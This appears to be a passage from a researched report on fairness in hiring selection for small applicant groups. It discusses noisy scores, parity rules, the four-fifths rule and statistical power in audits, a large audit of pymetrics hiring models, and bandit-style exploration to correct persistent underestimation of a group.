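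The results are weaker when merit is distributed differently in the two groups. Emelianov and colleagues treated the grades of 384,977 candidates in an Indian university entrance exam as true merit and added artificial noise to simulate unreliable scores. When the women's scores were much noisier than the men's, parity raised the merit of the candidates selected by up to about 20% compared with selecting on raw scores. When the noise was similar, parity lowered it by about 2% at low selection rates, because more men had very high grades.

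If scores are also biased against the small group, parity can lower quality instead of raising it. Suppose the scores in the example also underrated every member of the group by 0.6. Selecting on raw scores would then admit 7.5% of the group, and parity would raise that to 10%, further from the 5% at which quality peaks.

These comparisons assume that the employer's first choice is final. An earlier version of the work, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), adds a second stage in which the employer learns the true merit of everyone on a shortlist before hiring. Parity on the shortlist improves on raw scores if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the list of hires, or if it includes a large share of the applicants. For shortlists between these lengths, parity can do worse than raw scores, but the loss is much smaller than the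 gains at other lengths.

A second stage, such as an interview, also changes the case for adjusted scores. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have an expected merit of 1.0. The chance that true merit exceeds 2 is about 8% for the one from the small group and 1% for the other, because the employer knows less about the first. An employer that can interview both and reject those who do poorly has more to gain from the applicant whose merit is less certain, but the two tie when a shortlist is ranked by expected merit.

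### The older theory of pay

Economists have studied the same problem in wages. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) considers an employer that sees a noisy indicator of each worker's productivity and pays what it expects the worker to produce. Productivity has the same distribution in two groups of workers, but the indicator is less precise for one group.

With the reliabilities used above, each extra point of raw score adds 0.5 to a worker's pay in the noisier group and 0.8 in the other. High scorers in the noisier group therefore earn less than their counterparts in the other group, and low scorers earn more. These differences cancel out, so both groups receive the same average pay. A lower average wage for one group would need a cause besides unequal noise, such as employers who dislike uncertainty and pay less where there is more of it.

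Adjusting for unreliable scores hurts a group more when places are limited than when employers are setting pay. Low scorers look a little better after adjustment but still don't get jobs, so nothing offsets the high scorers' loss. A theory that predicts equal average pay therefore predicts unequal selection rates, even without prejudice or differences in merit.

### Applicants who adjust their effort

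So far merit has been fixed, but applicants can also change their effort in response to how an employer selects. In the later paper *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) let each applicant choose an effort m at a cost of Cm²/2. The applicant's merit is m plus a random term. A Bayesian employer knows each applicant's effort, sees a noisy score and selects a fixed share of applicants, who each receive a reward.

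When the reward is small and the employer is selective enough, the group with noisier scores is under-selected, as before. When the reward is large and effort is equally burdensome for both groups, the noisier group makes more effort on average, and the other group is under-selected. This happens because the employer gives less weight to a noisy score and more to the effort it knows about, so members of the noisier group can be more confident that enough effort will get them selected.

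If effort is harder for one group than the other and the reward is large enough, noise stops mattering and that group is under-selected. Suppose 6 applicants from the noisier group and 94 others compete for 10 places. As the reward grows, all six would eventually get a place if effort were equally hard for both groups, but none would if it were even slightly harder for the six. No real employer will see either outcome, but the contrast suggests that unequal access to training or preparation could easily outweigh unequal noise.

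Parity tends to even out effort between the groups. In some cases it also raises selection quality for a Bayesian employer, which can't happen when merit is fixed.

Emelianov and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier wage model by the economists Lundberg and Startz, in which the noisier group puts in less effort and earns less on average. In this model, a member of the noisier group who becomes more productive receives a smaller share of the gain. If the employer may not use group membership to set wages, both groups put in the same effort.

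The effort models give opposite predictions because the reward rises gradually with effort in one, while in the other applicants must clear a threshold to get it. Hiring has elements of both. Emelianov and colleagues assume that the employer knows every applicant's effort, though they note that their results can be extended to an employer that doesn't. They don't test the results on data about real applicants. The results are a reason to ask what preparation requires of each group, but they don't show that noise will help a small group.

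### The group's strongest members

*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) examines how unequal noise affects individuals. In its model, a selective college sees several noisy indicators of each student's skill, such as grades, recommendation letters and test scores. If letters systematically understate one group's skill, a college that knows the size of the bias can correct for it, but it cannot correct for noise in the same way because the indicators never contained the missing information.

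In the hiring example, the chance of selection for an applicant of given true merit is as follows, with the cut-off set to admit 10% of the large group:

| True merit | Large group | Small group, raw scores | Small group, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 19% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 87% | 71% | 38% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 94% | 76% |

An applicant with a merit of 2 is better than about 98% of people. If they belong to the small group, adjustment lowers their chance of selection by 33 percentage points, compared with 7 points for an average member of that group. In this example, the gap in selection chances between equally skilled members of the two groups is widest, at 49 points, for people with a merit of about 2. Garg and colleagues prove that the gap eventually shrinks to zero at the highest skill levels, where even a heavily discounted score is high enough for selection.

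With raw scores, the employer selects the small group at a higher rate than the large one, but its strong applicants are still less likely to be selected than equally strong applicants from the large group, because the extra places go to weaker applicants who scored well by luck. If "qualified" means being in the top tenth by true merit, the employer selects 68% of qualified applicants from the large group. From the small group, it selects 61% with raw scores, 47% under parity and 31% with adjusted scores. All three rules violate equal opportunity, to the small group's disadvantage.

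When selection rates are equal, the people hired from the small group also have a lower average merit than those from the large group (1.24 against 1.57), although merit is distributed identically in both groups. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that for any distributions of merit and error, not only normal ones, scaling up the noise at a fixed selection rate can never raise the average merit of those selected. An employer that adopts parity and later finds that its hires from the small group perform somewhat worse should not conclude that the group is weaker.

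Lu and Smits show that when an employer uses a low, fixed threshold, more noise in the scores can raise the average merit of those selected but make the selection worse overall, because the employer rejects many adequate applicants. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, this can happen only when about 80% or more of applicants would pass the threshold without noise.

### Better information about each applicant

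Only better measurement helps the group's strong candidates without also selecting more of its weak ones. It can also make the choice between raw and adjusted scores matter less. But adding another test has its own drawback if some applicants can't take it.

Suppose one component of the score is a test whose noise has a variance of 2 in both groups. If an employer using adjusted scores drops the test, the small group's selection rate falls from 5.3% to 2.5%, because the test supplied half of what the employer knew about the small group but only an eighth of what it knew about the large one. If the employer requires the test, members of the small group who can't take it are excluded. Dropping the test would then raise the group's selection rate only if fewer than about 48% of its members could take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. In simulations with data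 from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved every measure and others in which it worsened them all.

With six applicants, an employer can also assess each one several times. Arbuzov gives the noise variance of an average of k assessments as V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), where V is the noise variance of a single assessment and ρ is the correlation between the assessments' errors. Four independent work samples would cut the small group's noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the same as in the large group. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 10% under either kind of score. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same interviewer marked all four samples, the variance would fall only to 0.625, and the small group's selection rate under adjusted scores would rise only to about 7%.

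## Testing whether a small group is being under-selected

A small group can lose places because of a poorly fitted model, unequal noise, prejudice or chance. To rule out chance, an auditor has to decide which decisions to count together, calculate selection rates and their ratio, test the difference, allow for the number of tests and report how uncertain the result is. When only six members of a group apply, the usual methods for nearly all of these steps go wrong.

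### One job or all jobs

Suppose a firm fills two kinds of job. For the first, it selects 60 of 100 applicants (60%) from the large group and 36 of 80 (45%) from the small one. For the second, it selects 40 of 400 (10%) from the large group and 1 of 20 (5%) from the small one. The small group is selected at a lower rate for both jobs. But across both jobs combined, the firm selects 37% of the small group and only 20% of the large one, because most of the small group applied for the job that was easier to get and most of the large group applied for the harder one.

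The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978, call for examining the selection process for each job (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The drawback is that each comparison covers few people.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by making the comparison separately for each job or hiring round and then adding the results. For each one, the auditor calculates how many places the small group would get on average if the employer drew names at random, and subtracts that from the number it actually got. In the two-job example, the group is 6.7 places short in the first job and 1.0 short in the second, so 7.6 short in total (the figures are rounded).

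This sum can still hide unequal treatment if a firm favours a group for one job and disfavours it for another, because the two differences cancel. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with a European job platform of over 10 million candidates that wanted separate figures for jobs, companies and the whole platform for this reason. An auditor of a small group needs both the total, which includes enough people to test, and the figures for each job, which show the direction of any difference.

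### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. This means that a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group. The Guidelines use "adverse impact" to mean a substantially different rate of selection. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The copy kept by the US Department of Labor adds that when the numbers are too small to be reliable, evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the selection procedure elsewhere may be considered. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has been preparing to rescind its part of the Guidelines,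 but auditors can use the calculation whatever its legal force.

In the running example, 6 of 100 applicants come from the small group and there are 10 places. The table lists the possible results of one round and the chance of each if the employer chose ten applicants at random. The last column gives the z-statistic, which we explain below.

| Places for the small group | Chance in a random draw | Impact ratio | Group with the ratio below 0.8 | z |
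|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 0 | Small | −0.84 |
| 1 | 36.9% | 0.57 | Large | 0.56 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.26 | Large | 1.97 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.15 | Large | 3.37 |

Every possible result fails the rule. If none of the six candidates in the small group gets a place, the rule flags the small group. If one does, the selection rates are 16.7% for the small group and 9.6% for the large group, and the rule flags the large group instead. The rule is therefore not useful for judging a single round of this size.

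Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, make the same criticism with two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have flagged it for adverse impact on men. They reasonably call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, though by a standard test, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time.

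They also object that the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75. One that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with 0.81, although hiring Black applicants at the white rate would give jobs to another 17 in every 100 of them, compared with 1 in 200 at the first employer.

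Adding groups makes false alarms more likely, because the rule compares each group with whichever one happened to have the highest selection rate. If eight groups of 50 applicants all have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will average about 60% and the lowest about 40%, a ratio of 0.66 without any discrimination. Each group would need roughly 160 applicants for that ratio to reach 0.8. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates such figures for up to ten groups and concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and also flags fair practices a substantial fraction of the time.

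### Could chance explain the difference?

The usual check is the two-sample z-test, which divides the difference in selection rates by the difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, provided the samples are large enough for the normal approximation.

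With only six applicants from the small group, as in the running example, the test could never find that the employer under-selects them, because the table shows that z can't go below −0.84. The test also finds over-selection too easily. If two of the six are selected, z is 1.97, just past the threshold, yet a random draw gives the small group two or more places 11% of the time.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible draws. It treats the number of applicants in each group and the number of places as fixed, which suits a top-k rule, since the employer really does have ten places. If the draw ignores groups, the number of places k that go to the small group follows the hypergeometric distribution:

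P(k) = C(6, k) × C(94, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For k = 0 this is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 × 85/95, or 52.2%. The p-value for under-selection is the chance of a result at least as unfavourable to the group as the one observed. The lowest it can be in one round is therefore 52%, ten times the usual threshold.

The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development summarises a 1986 case, *Davis v. City of Milwaukee*, that compared a practice's effect on at most seven minority members with its effect on 82 white people. The sample was ruled too small for a meaningful conclusion.

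Adding rounds makes under-selection easier to detect, but only slowly. If every round has the same numbers of candidates and selections, and the draws are independent, the chance that no one from the small group is selected is 27% over two rounds, 7.4% over four and 3.9% over five. The group would therefore have to go five rounds without a selection for that probability to fall below 5%. This is a one-sided test for under-selection. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the group's favour, would need six rounds.

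The auditor can test the group's total over many rounds instead of waiting for an unbroken run of zeros. Over 20 rounds, a random draw would give the group 12 places on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so five places or fewer would be significant. But the auditor must choose the rounds in advance. An auditor who starts counting at a bad run, or who retests after every round and stops at the first alarm, will find significant shortfalls much more than 5% of the time even if selection is random.

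A confidence interval is more informative than a finding of "not significant". After one round with no selections, an exact 95% interval for the group's underlying selection rate runs from 0% to 46%, which is too wide for a non-significant result to count as evidence that the employer treats the group fairly. After five such rounds the upper end is 11.6%, and after six it is 9.7%, which excludes a rate of 10%.

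### How many applicants a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. When the comparison group is very large and its selection rate is s₀, the number of applicants needed from a small group with rate s₁ is roughly

n = ( 1.96√(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84√(s₁(1 − s₁)) )² / (s₀ − s₁)².

| Selection rate, large group | Selection rate, small group | Impact ratio | Applicants needed from the small group |
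|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 190 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 1,670 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 240 |

Detecting a selection rate of 40% against 50%, right at the four-fifths threshold, takes about 190 applicants from the small group, or about 390 from each group if the comparison group is no larger. Detecting the same ratio at the running example's selection rate of 10% takes about 1,670 applicants from the small group, and an employer that gets six per round would need more than 250 rounds to collect them. A given ratio is harder to detect when selection rates are low, although Raghavan and Kim point out that a given difference in percentage points is easier to detect when rates are close to 0 or 1.

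Most of the disparities in the previous section are also impractical to detect. With reliability-adjusted scores, the small group got 0.33 places per round instead of 0.6, and an auditor would need about 50 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that shortfall.

Testing an earlier stage of hiring can increase statistical power. If a screening tool passes 58% of applicants, the chance that it would reject all six from the small group at random is only about 0.5%. An employer can therefore detect complete exclusion at a lenient first screen in one round, which it could not do at the point of hire. Detecting milder disparities still takes many applicants.

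### Testing 1,746 positions at once

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a deployed hiring algorithm, shows how much the choice of unit matters. It uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look further.

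Across all positions combined, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the four-fifths threshold, and earlier work by pymetrics researchers had found the same. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and its z-statistic was significant.

When an audit tests hundreds of positions, some will appear to under-select a group by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in place k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. That result and all those before it count as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. With 772 tests, for example, the 80th smallest p-value would have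 to be about 0.005 or less to meet its threshold.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the corrected column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
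| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The correction reduces the number of positions flagged for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6, and the number flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82. Chance is not a plausible explanation for those 82 as a whole. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the tools had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

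Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The corresponding figures were 35% for Black men and 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the difference may come from the method, because splitting applicants by both race and gender means each group is compared with the best performer among more and smaller groups. When Bommasani and colleagues compared only women with men, they found adverse impact on women in under 2% of positions.

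The study covers small groups less well than its size suggests. It tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis for Black applicants. As worded, the cut-off counts applicants of all races together, so a position could pass it with only a handful of Black applicants, where the z-test has the weaknesses described above. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact because applicants are missing and untested positions may also show adverse impact.

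They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. The results therefore show unequal selection rates that chance can't explain, but not whether the models misjudged anyone or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact existed.

When employers share a vendor, applying widely also protects applicants less than it normally would. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. To test whether these applicants had chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant in the sample would have received at least 52 recommendations. But if applicants picked from a realistic range of jobs, they would need 25 applications, rather than the 10 expected under independence, to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. Because the decisions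 are correlated, an auditor also can't treat ten employers with the same vendor as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose one procedure for groups of any size. It counts the selected and rejected applicants inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which is similar to the z-test. At a selection rate of 10%, a group would need about 300 applicants to have 30 selected. If any count is below 30, the procedure uses a Bayesian test, which combines a prior belief about the selection rates with the counts to give a range of plausible differences between the rates. If the 95% range excludes zero, the procedure reports a disparity.

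In the running example with no selections, their default prior gives a 95% range for the small group's underlying rate from about 14 percentage points below the large group's rate to 30 points above it. There is a 56% probability that the small group's rate is lower. These figures describe the evidence much better than an impact ratio of 0 does.

The default prior produces an odd estimate, though. It treats every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the expected rate for each group is 50% before any data are included. After six rejections, the small group's estimated rate is still 12.5%, against 11.5% for the large group, so the employer appears to slightly favour a group from which it selected nobody. A prior centred on 10%, with the weight of ten earlier applicants, would lower the small group's estimate to 6.3%. Ferrara and colleagues allow for priors based on past results.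 An employer that hires selectively should use one and report how much the answer depends on it, as with the amount of partial pooling.

If a sample is very small, no reasonably weak prior will make a disparity detectable. Ferrara and colleagues identify a "no-power" zone of group sizes for which even total rejection would not be significant. When an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, to leave the zone. This figure can be checked for the default prior and a very large comparison group. After n straight rejections, the probability that the group's true selection rate is 10% or more is 0.9 to the power n + 1, which first falls below 2.5% at n = 35. When the employer rejects only half of all applicants, a group of ten can show a disparity if at least nine are rejected.

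Working out the zone before the audit is probably the most useful part of the method. An auditor who knows that a group of six can't produce a significant result in one round can plan for several rounds, or say at the outset that the audit will be inconclusive. In very large samples, Raghavan and Kim warn, a significance test will detect differences too small to matter. The size of the difference then deserves more attention than the p-value.

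### How small groups drop out of audits

Audit rules often let auditors leave out small groups because small numbers give erratic ratios. The Guidelines call for yearly determinations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant labour force or workforce. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules let the auditor exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratio calculations. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

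A group's percentage of the pool is a poor guide to whether it is large enough to test. In a dataset of 4.2 million applications like the one from pymetrics, a category with 80,000 applications falls below a 2% threshold, although its selection rate would be known almost exactly. In a pool of 100, a category with only two applicants meets that threshold. A minimum number of applicants makes more sense, and the platform that worked with He and colleagues asked for one, along with an estimate of how reliable each result is. But a minimum applied to each position separately can exclude a group from every test, even if it has hundreds of applicants in total.

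Pooling data to avoid small numbers can hide adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's example calculation for Local Law 144 appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers, which would have hidden most of the adverse impact they found.

Some fairness measures give small groups less weight instead of excluding them. Ferrara and colleagues describe one that multiplies the difference in selection rates by the group's share of the population. If none of the six applicants is selected, a difference of 10.6 percentage points becomes 0.6 points, so a threshold strict enough to flag it would be extremely strict for everyone else.

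Missing data shrink groups further. If only 40% of applicants reported their group, as with race in the pymetrics data, an auditor would know of two or three of the six. In Europe, data protection law generally bars employers from collecting sensitive attributes such as ethnicity for this purpose, and an applicant's consent may not count as freely given. He et al. propose that an independent third party ask for the data after applicants have their results. Cryptographic methods would then calculate each group's rates without revealing anyone's answers. Unlike privacy methods that add random noise, these don't make estimates from a small sample less precise.

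### What selection rates can't show

A model that scores everyone at random will pass a test of selection rates unless chance produces a gap between groups. The shared model that relied on the timed test may also pass, even though it chose the wrong members of the small group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a related case in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

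Passing a test before deployment is even weaker evidence. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer can choose the test data, for example by adding well-qualified members of a group or keeping the dataset so small that no difference could be statistically significant. Honest developers can also guess wrong about who will apply. Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact from every model before use, but Bommasani and colleagues found it in many of the positions when the models were used on real applicants.

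Raghavan and Kim would add three checks before deployment: how well scores predict performance overall, how well they predict it within each group, and whether people with the same score perform equally well regardless of group. These checks can catch failures that selection rates miss, but they require performance records, and the small group has only 40. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.3 among those 40 hires, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.56. For the same correlation among the other 1,960 hires, the interval would be 0.26 to 0.34. The employer therefore could not tell whether its scores predict performance better for the small group than for everyone else, or not at all.

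If supervisors' ratings are biased against the small group, a model that copies them will look accurate in all three checks. Comparing selection rates doesn't require those ratings, so it can still reveal a persistent shortfall if someone keeps combining the results across hiring rounds.

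## Why underestimation persists in repeated hiring and how exploration corrects it

An employer that hires every year learns only from the people it hires. If it underestimates a group so badly that it hires none of its members, it gets no new evidence to correct the mistake. Exploration, or hiring partly to learn, can provide that evidence.

### Hiring as a bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull gives information only about the machine played. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best record so far, a few unlucky pulls can make them abandon the best machine permanently. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some features of each option before choosing, as an employer sees an application.

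Komiyama and Noda (2024), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a hiring market this way. In each round, a new employer sees a new set of applicants and hires one of them. Everyone then learns how well that person performs, and nobody learns anything about the rest. Performance depends on an applicant's characteristics and on luck. With a single characteristic x,

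performance = θ × x + luck,

where the weight θ could differ between groups. Employers don't know θ, so they estimate it separately for each group by ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls estimates towards zero to keep them stable when records are few:

estimate of θ = (sum of x × performance) / (sum of x² + λ).

The sums run over the group's past hires, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Each employer then hires the applicant with the highest estimated performance. Komiyama and Noda call this rule laissez-faire, and bandit researchers call it greedy.

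In the paper's main results, the groups have the same θ and the same distribution of x, but employers don't know this. Any lasting exclusion is therefore purely a mistake. It is unfair to the excluded group and adds to regret, the total merit lost compared with a policy that used the true θ from the start.

### How two bad records can exclude a group

A calculation shows how the mistake persists. Suppose θ is 1 in both groups, and take the other values from Komiyama and Noda's simulations: x has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, luck has a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 1. The small group has two past hires, both with x = 3. They should have performed at 3, but both had bad luck and performed at 1. The estimate of θ is then 6/19, or 0.32, so employers value everyone in the group at about a third of their true worth. The average performance of two such hires would be this low or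 lower about 8% of the time.

If each round has one applicant from each group, the underestimate is unlikely to last. The large group's applicant is sometimes weak, so the small group's applicant gets the job in about 16% of rounds. Each of those hires adds a record, and on average the new records pull the estimate back up.

When ten people from the large group apply, at least one is nearly always good. The best of the ten typically has an x of about 6, and a member of the small group would need an x of about 19 to look equally good. Even counting the rounds in which all ten are weak, someone from the small group gets the job only about once in 200,000 rounds.

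### Why the number of competitors matters

Komiyama and Noda call it perpetual underestimation when nobody hires from a group again after an initial sample, and they prove two theorems about how this depends on the mix of applicants.

With one applicant from each group per round, expected regret after N rounds is at most C√N. Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles this limit on the total loss, so the average loss per hire keeps falling and the market corrects itself. This correction may take a long time, though. C is larger when applicants are similar, because the large group's applicant is then rarely weak enough to lose to an underestimated competitor. C grows roughly as exp(m²/2), where m is the mean of x divided by its standard deviation. This factor is about 3 when m is 1.5 and about 90 when m is 3.

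The other theorem covers rounds with one applicant from the small group and more than log₂N from the large one, again with a single characteristic. The small group is then perpetually underestimated with a probability that shrinks very slowly, if at all, as N grows (at worst like the inverse of a power of log N). Apart from such logarithmic factors, regret grows in proportion to N, so the average loss per hire hardly falls.

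The threshold, log₂N, is low: just under 10 for 1,000 rounds. Each applicant from the large group has an even chance of being above average, so the chance that ten such applicants are all below average is 1 in 1,024. In 1,000 rounds, employers can therefore expect about one in which the competition is that weak. With 20 applicants from the large group, they can expect one such round in about a million.

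In simulations, Komiyama and Noda kept two applicants from the small group in every round and varied the number from the large group between 2 and 100. They ran each case 4,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run, and the small group always began with two past hires. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more frequent with each increase in the large group's size.

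The running example is less extreme, even though 94 of its 100 applicants come from the large group. The employer fills ten places, so a member of the small group has to beat only the tenth-best competitor. The group also has 40 past hires instead of two. With one characteristic and the values above, the standard error of θ would be about 0.09. If the estimate were two standard errors too low, the group would get about 0.2 places per round instead of 0.6, which is a serious shortfall but not permanent exclusion. Permanent exclusion through bad luck alone is a danger mainly when a group has only a handful of past hires, or when the model has too many features to estimate each one's effect well from 40 records.

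### Separate models create the trap

The employers in this model underestimate the small group because they estimate θ separately for each group. The groups are identical, so employers who fit one model to both would learn θ from the large group's many records and apply it correctly to the small group, whose two unlucky hires would barely affect the estimate. Partial pooling would also reduce the error.

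A shared model can also underestimate a small group permanently. The one that relied on the timed test ranked the group's best workers near the middle of the pool, so the employer would not hire them and would not get the records that could reveal the error. This error comes from real differences between groups, whereas a group-specific model's permanent errors come from noise. In both cases, the employer can correct the error only by hiring people it would reject based on its current estimates.

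### An exploration bonus and when to withdraw it

The standard remedy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The employer ranks applicants by the highest performance that is still plausible given the evidence, rather than by their estimated performance. The gap between this upper bound and the estimate is the exploration bonus, which is large when there are few records and shrinks as records accumulate.

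In the example with two unlucky hires, the standard error of the small group's θ is 2/√19, or 0.46. Adding a bonus of two standard errors to the estimate of 0.32 gives 1.24. For the large group, after another hundred hires, the same calculation gives about 1.06. The small group would win the job in roughly one round in six, somewhat more than its fair share of one in eleven. As its members perform well, the estimate of θ rises, the bonus falls and the excess disappears. If they had performed badly, the estimate would have stayed low while the bonus fell, and the employer would have stopped hiring them.

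Komiyama and Noda use an interval wider than two standard errors, because ordinary intervals aren't valid when past results determine who gets hired next. They prove that the UCB rule keeps regret to about √N however unbalanced the pool is. No rule can guarantee slower growth, apart from logarithmic factors.

An employer that hires once has no reason to follow this rule, since it bears the loss from exploring and later employers get the benefit. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose that a government pay each employer a subsidy equal to the bonus of the person it hires. The total subsidy also grows as √N, so the payments never end. Their hybrid rule drops the bonus for an applicant once it is small compared with the spread of estimated merit within the applicant's group. After that, ordinary variation between applicants is enough for some of the group to be hired. Regret still grows only as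 √N, but the total subsidy barely grows with N. In their simulations, the hybrid had slightly lower regret than the permanent bonus, required much less subsidy, and never produced perpetual underestimation.

Employers could also start by hiring at random until they have enough records. In the simulations, perpetual underestimation under laissez-faire became much less of a problem only after at least 50 random hires, about eight of them from the small group. The hybrid cost less than even 20 random hires, because it explores only where estimates are still uncertain.

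### The Rooney Rule as a way to learn

Subsidies are hard to administer, so Komiyama and Noda also analyse the Rooney Rule, which requires every employer to interview at least one applicant from each group. In this version of the model, the employer picks two finalists by their characteristics, learns more about both at interview and hires one.

Adding interviews alone leaves perpetual underestimation much as before, because employers who may choose any two finalists usually choose both from the large group. For 1,000 rounds, the theorem requires 14 applicants from the large group instead of 10. Under the Rooney Rule, one finalist comes from the small group. Sometimes that finalist interviews so well that the employer hires them despite the low estimate, and the record of that hire starts to correct the error. If interviews reveal little, however, employers almost never hire the underestimated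 finalist, and correction can take an extremely long time.

When one group supplies most of the applicants, its second-best applicant is usually better than the best from the other group. Because the rule requires the employer to interview one person from each group, the employer loses some merit on average in every round, even after it has learned θ perfectly. In the simulations, this loss gave the permanent rule higher total regret than laissez-faire. Applying the rule for the first 100 rounds and then dropping it led to lower regret and fairer hiring. The result assumes identical groups and accurate performance records, so it supports ending the rule when underestimation from scarce data is the only problem to correct.

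### A test on one firm's applications

Li and colleagues retrospectively tested an exploration bonus on real applications. The firm they studied chooses whom to interview, and the outcome is whether an interviewed applicant gets and accepts an offer. They trained a model on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used it to choose among 39,947 applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, always picking as many people as the firm's recruiters had.

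The comparison model used supervised learning to rank applicants by their estimated chance of being hired. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who wasn't, it ranked the hired one higher only 64% of the time. The exploring model added a bonus of 1.96 times a measure of how unusual an applicant was compared with those in the training data. The measure covered every feature, including education, work history and location, so a White applicant with a rare degree could get a large bonus too. Both models updated their training data after every 100 applicants.

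Black and Hispanic applicants sent 13% of the applications in this period. The last column is the estimated share of interviewees whom the firm would have hired.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Supervised model with group quotas | 18.6% | about 10% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
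| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | slightly below 27% |

The exploring model improved on the recruiters in both diversity and hiring rate. Its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the supervised model's, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees was nearly six times as large. Women made up 41% of the supervised model's selections and 38% of the exploring model's, compared with 34% of the recruiters'.

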